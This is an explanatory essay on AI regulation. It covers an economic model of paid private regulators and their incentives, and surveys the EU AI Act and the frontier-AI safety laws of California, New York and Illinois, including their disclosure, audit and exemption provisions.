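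A government bounty of 2 for catching unsafe conduct fails because the payments stop once the regulator succeeds. When developers are unsafe, a careful regulator expects to earn 1.2 in bounties, which leaves a profit of 0.2 after costs of 1. Developers respond by becoming safe, so the regulator earns no bounties and loses 1. It then stops investing, and developers become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend always paying the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 2, a careful regulator deters its developers and makes a profit of 1. A careless one loses the payment when its developers cut corners, and earns nothing. The smallest payment that keeps regulators careful is

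extra cost of careful work / (1 − p²)

where p is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe developer. The chance is squared because each regulator oversees two developers and has to catch both to keep its payment. If p is zero, the payment has to exceed 1, and if p is 50 per cent it has to exceed 1.33.

A very large payment can also lead to over-regulation. When it exceeds about 2.8, careful work is profitable even if developers ignore it, so regulators stay strict where the danger is low and slow down useful work. Bova and colleagues measure over-regulation by developers' payoffs, and accept that large harm to outsiders would justify a larger payment.

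The government also has to discover what a private regulator missed before it can withhold the payment. It therefore still needs its own experts, although they could check a sample of cases instead of every model. Bova and colleagues report that, in their model, such a market balances safety and innovation better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain.

### What the new laws require

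Recent laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group. Developers must typically publish a plan for managing risks, report on models and notify the authorities of incidents. Qi likewise describes SB 53 as requiring disclosure but not quality tests.

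The EU places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They have to run adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and report incidents. These duties make developers look for dangers but don't set a score that the model has to reach, so Qi goes too far in treating them as a minimum quality standard. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a safety floor for high-risk uses of AI, where a provider has to show that its system meets the requirements before selling it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

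Illinois's AI safety law requires audits, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as closely modelled on the other two. Like them, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to adopt a plan for managing risks. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

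The Illinois law targets disasters rather than everyday errors. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The threshold for the law's stricter requirements is $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Daily Herald.

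California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a voluntary system instead. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it sets up independent organisations to assess AI models and requires them to have suitable expertise. An earlier version went further by having a state commission write both minimum standards and more demanding ones for auditors to use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

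The table shows the position in early October 2026.

| Law | What it mainly requires | Who is exempt | When it applies | Most relevant model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for general-purpose models | Tests and incident reports | Models at or below 10²⁵ operations | Since August 2025 | A standard corrects timing only if it can block a release |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Smaller developers, from the duty to adopt a risk plan | Signed September 2025 | Promises work if rivals can see and trust them |
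| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Smaller developers, from the duty to adopt a risk plan | January 2027 | The same result as for SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and a yearly audit | Developers below the revenue threshold, from the audit | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Auditors stay careful if missing a fault costs them money |
| California SB 813 | Nothing, since assessment is voluntary | Any developer that does not take part | January 2027 | Developers join only if they gain from it |

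The date for New York comes from Mondaq (April 2026), and the dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the three states' laws sets a minimum safety level for releasing a model, so Qi's favourable result for standards has little bearing on them. Qi's result for voluntary promises is more relevant. If both developers in the example credibly promised to wait until 2.40 years, welfare would be almost as high as under the best standard. Such promises work only if rivals can see whether a developer keeps its word and the developer loses by breaking it. Disclosure laws help rivals check, and an audit makes a broken promise harder to hide.

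However, developers decide what to promise. A developer might plan two months of tests for most models but want to cut testing to one month when a rival is close. If an auditor will check its published plan, its safest choice is to promise only one month. Audits could therefore make published plans more reliable but less ambitious, unless the law also sets a minimum.

A yearly audit does little to delay releases, including those of useful products, because a developer can release several models between audits. The auditor may find a skipped test only after the model is public. The audit's effect on safety depends on whether developers fear what the auditor will report.

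Illinois developers also choose and pay their auditors. In Bova and colleagues' model, a regulator works carefully because it loses its payment when it misses unsafe conduct. Requiring auditors to be independent does not create this incentive. The state could add it by re-examining a sample of audits and making auditors repay their fees if they missed a serious violation.

The exemptions matter most when an exempt developer is close to winning the race. A revenue threshold, unlike one based on spending or computing power, does not become outdated as training gets cheaper. But it can miss a developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little, or one that gives its models away. The EU's threshold would cover such a developer if it trained a large enough model. Qi cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted more than 30 models above that threshold, from 12 developers, by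 mid-2025.

Similar laws across states keep compliance costs down. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions fit, because the three laws impose mostly the same duties but only Illinois requires an audit. A developer that sells in all three states will need the audit anyway, so California and New York could require it too at little extra cost if they accepted the same auditor's report.
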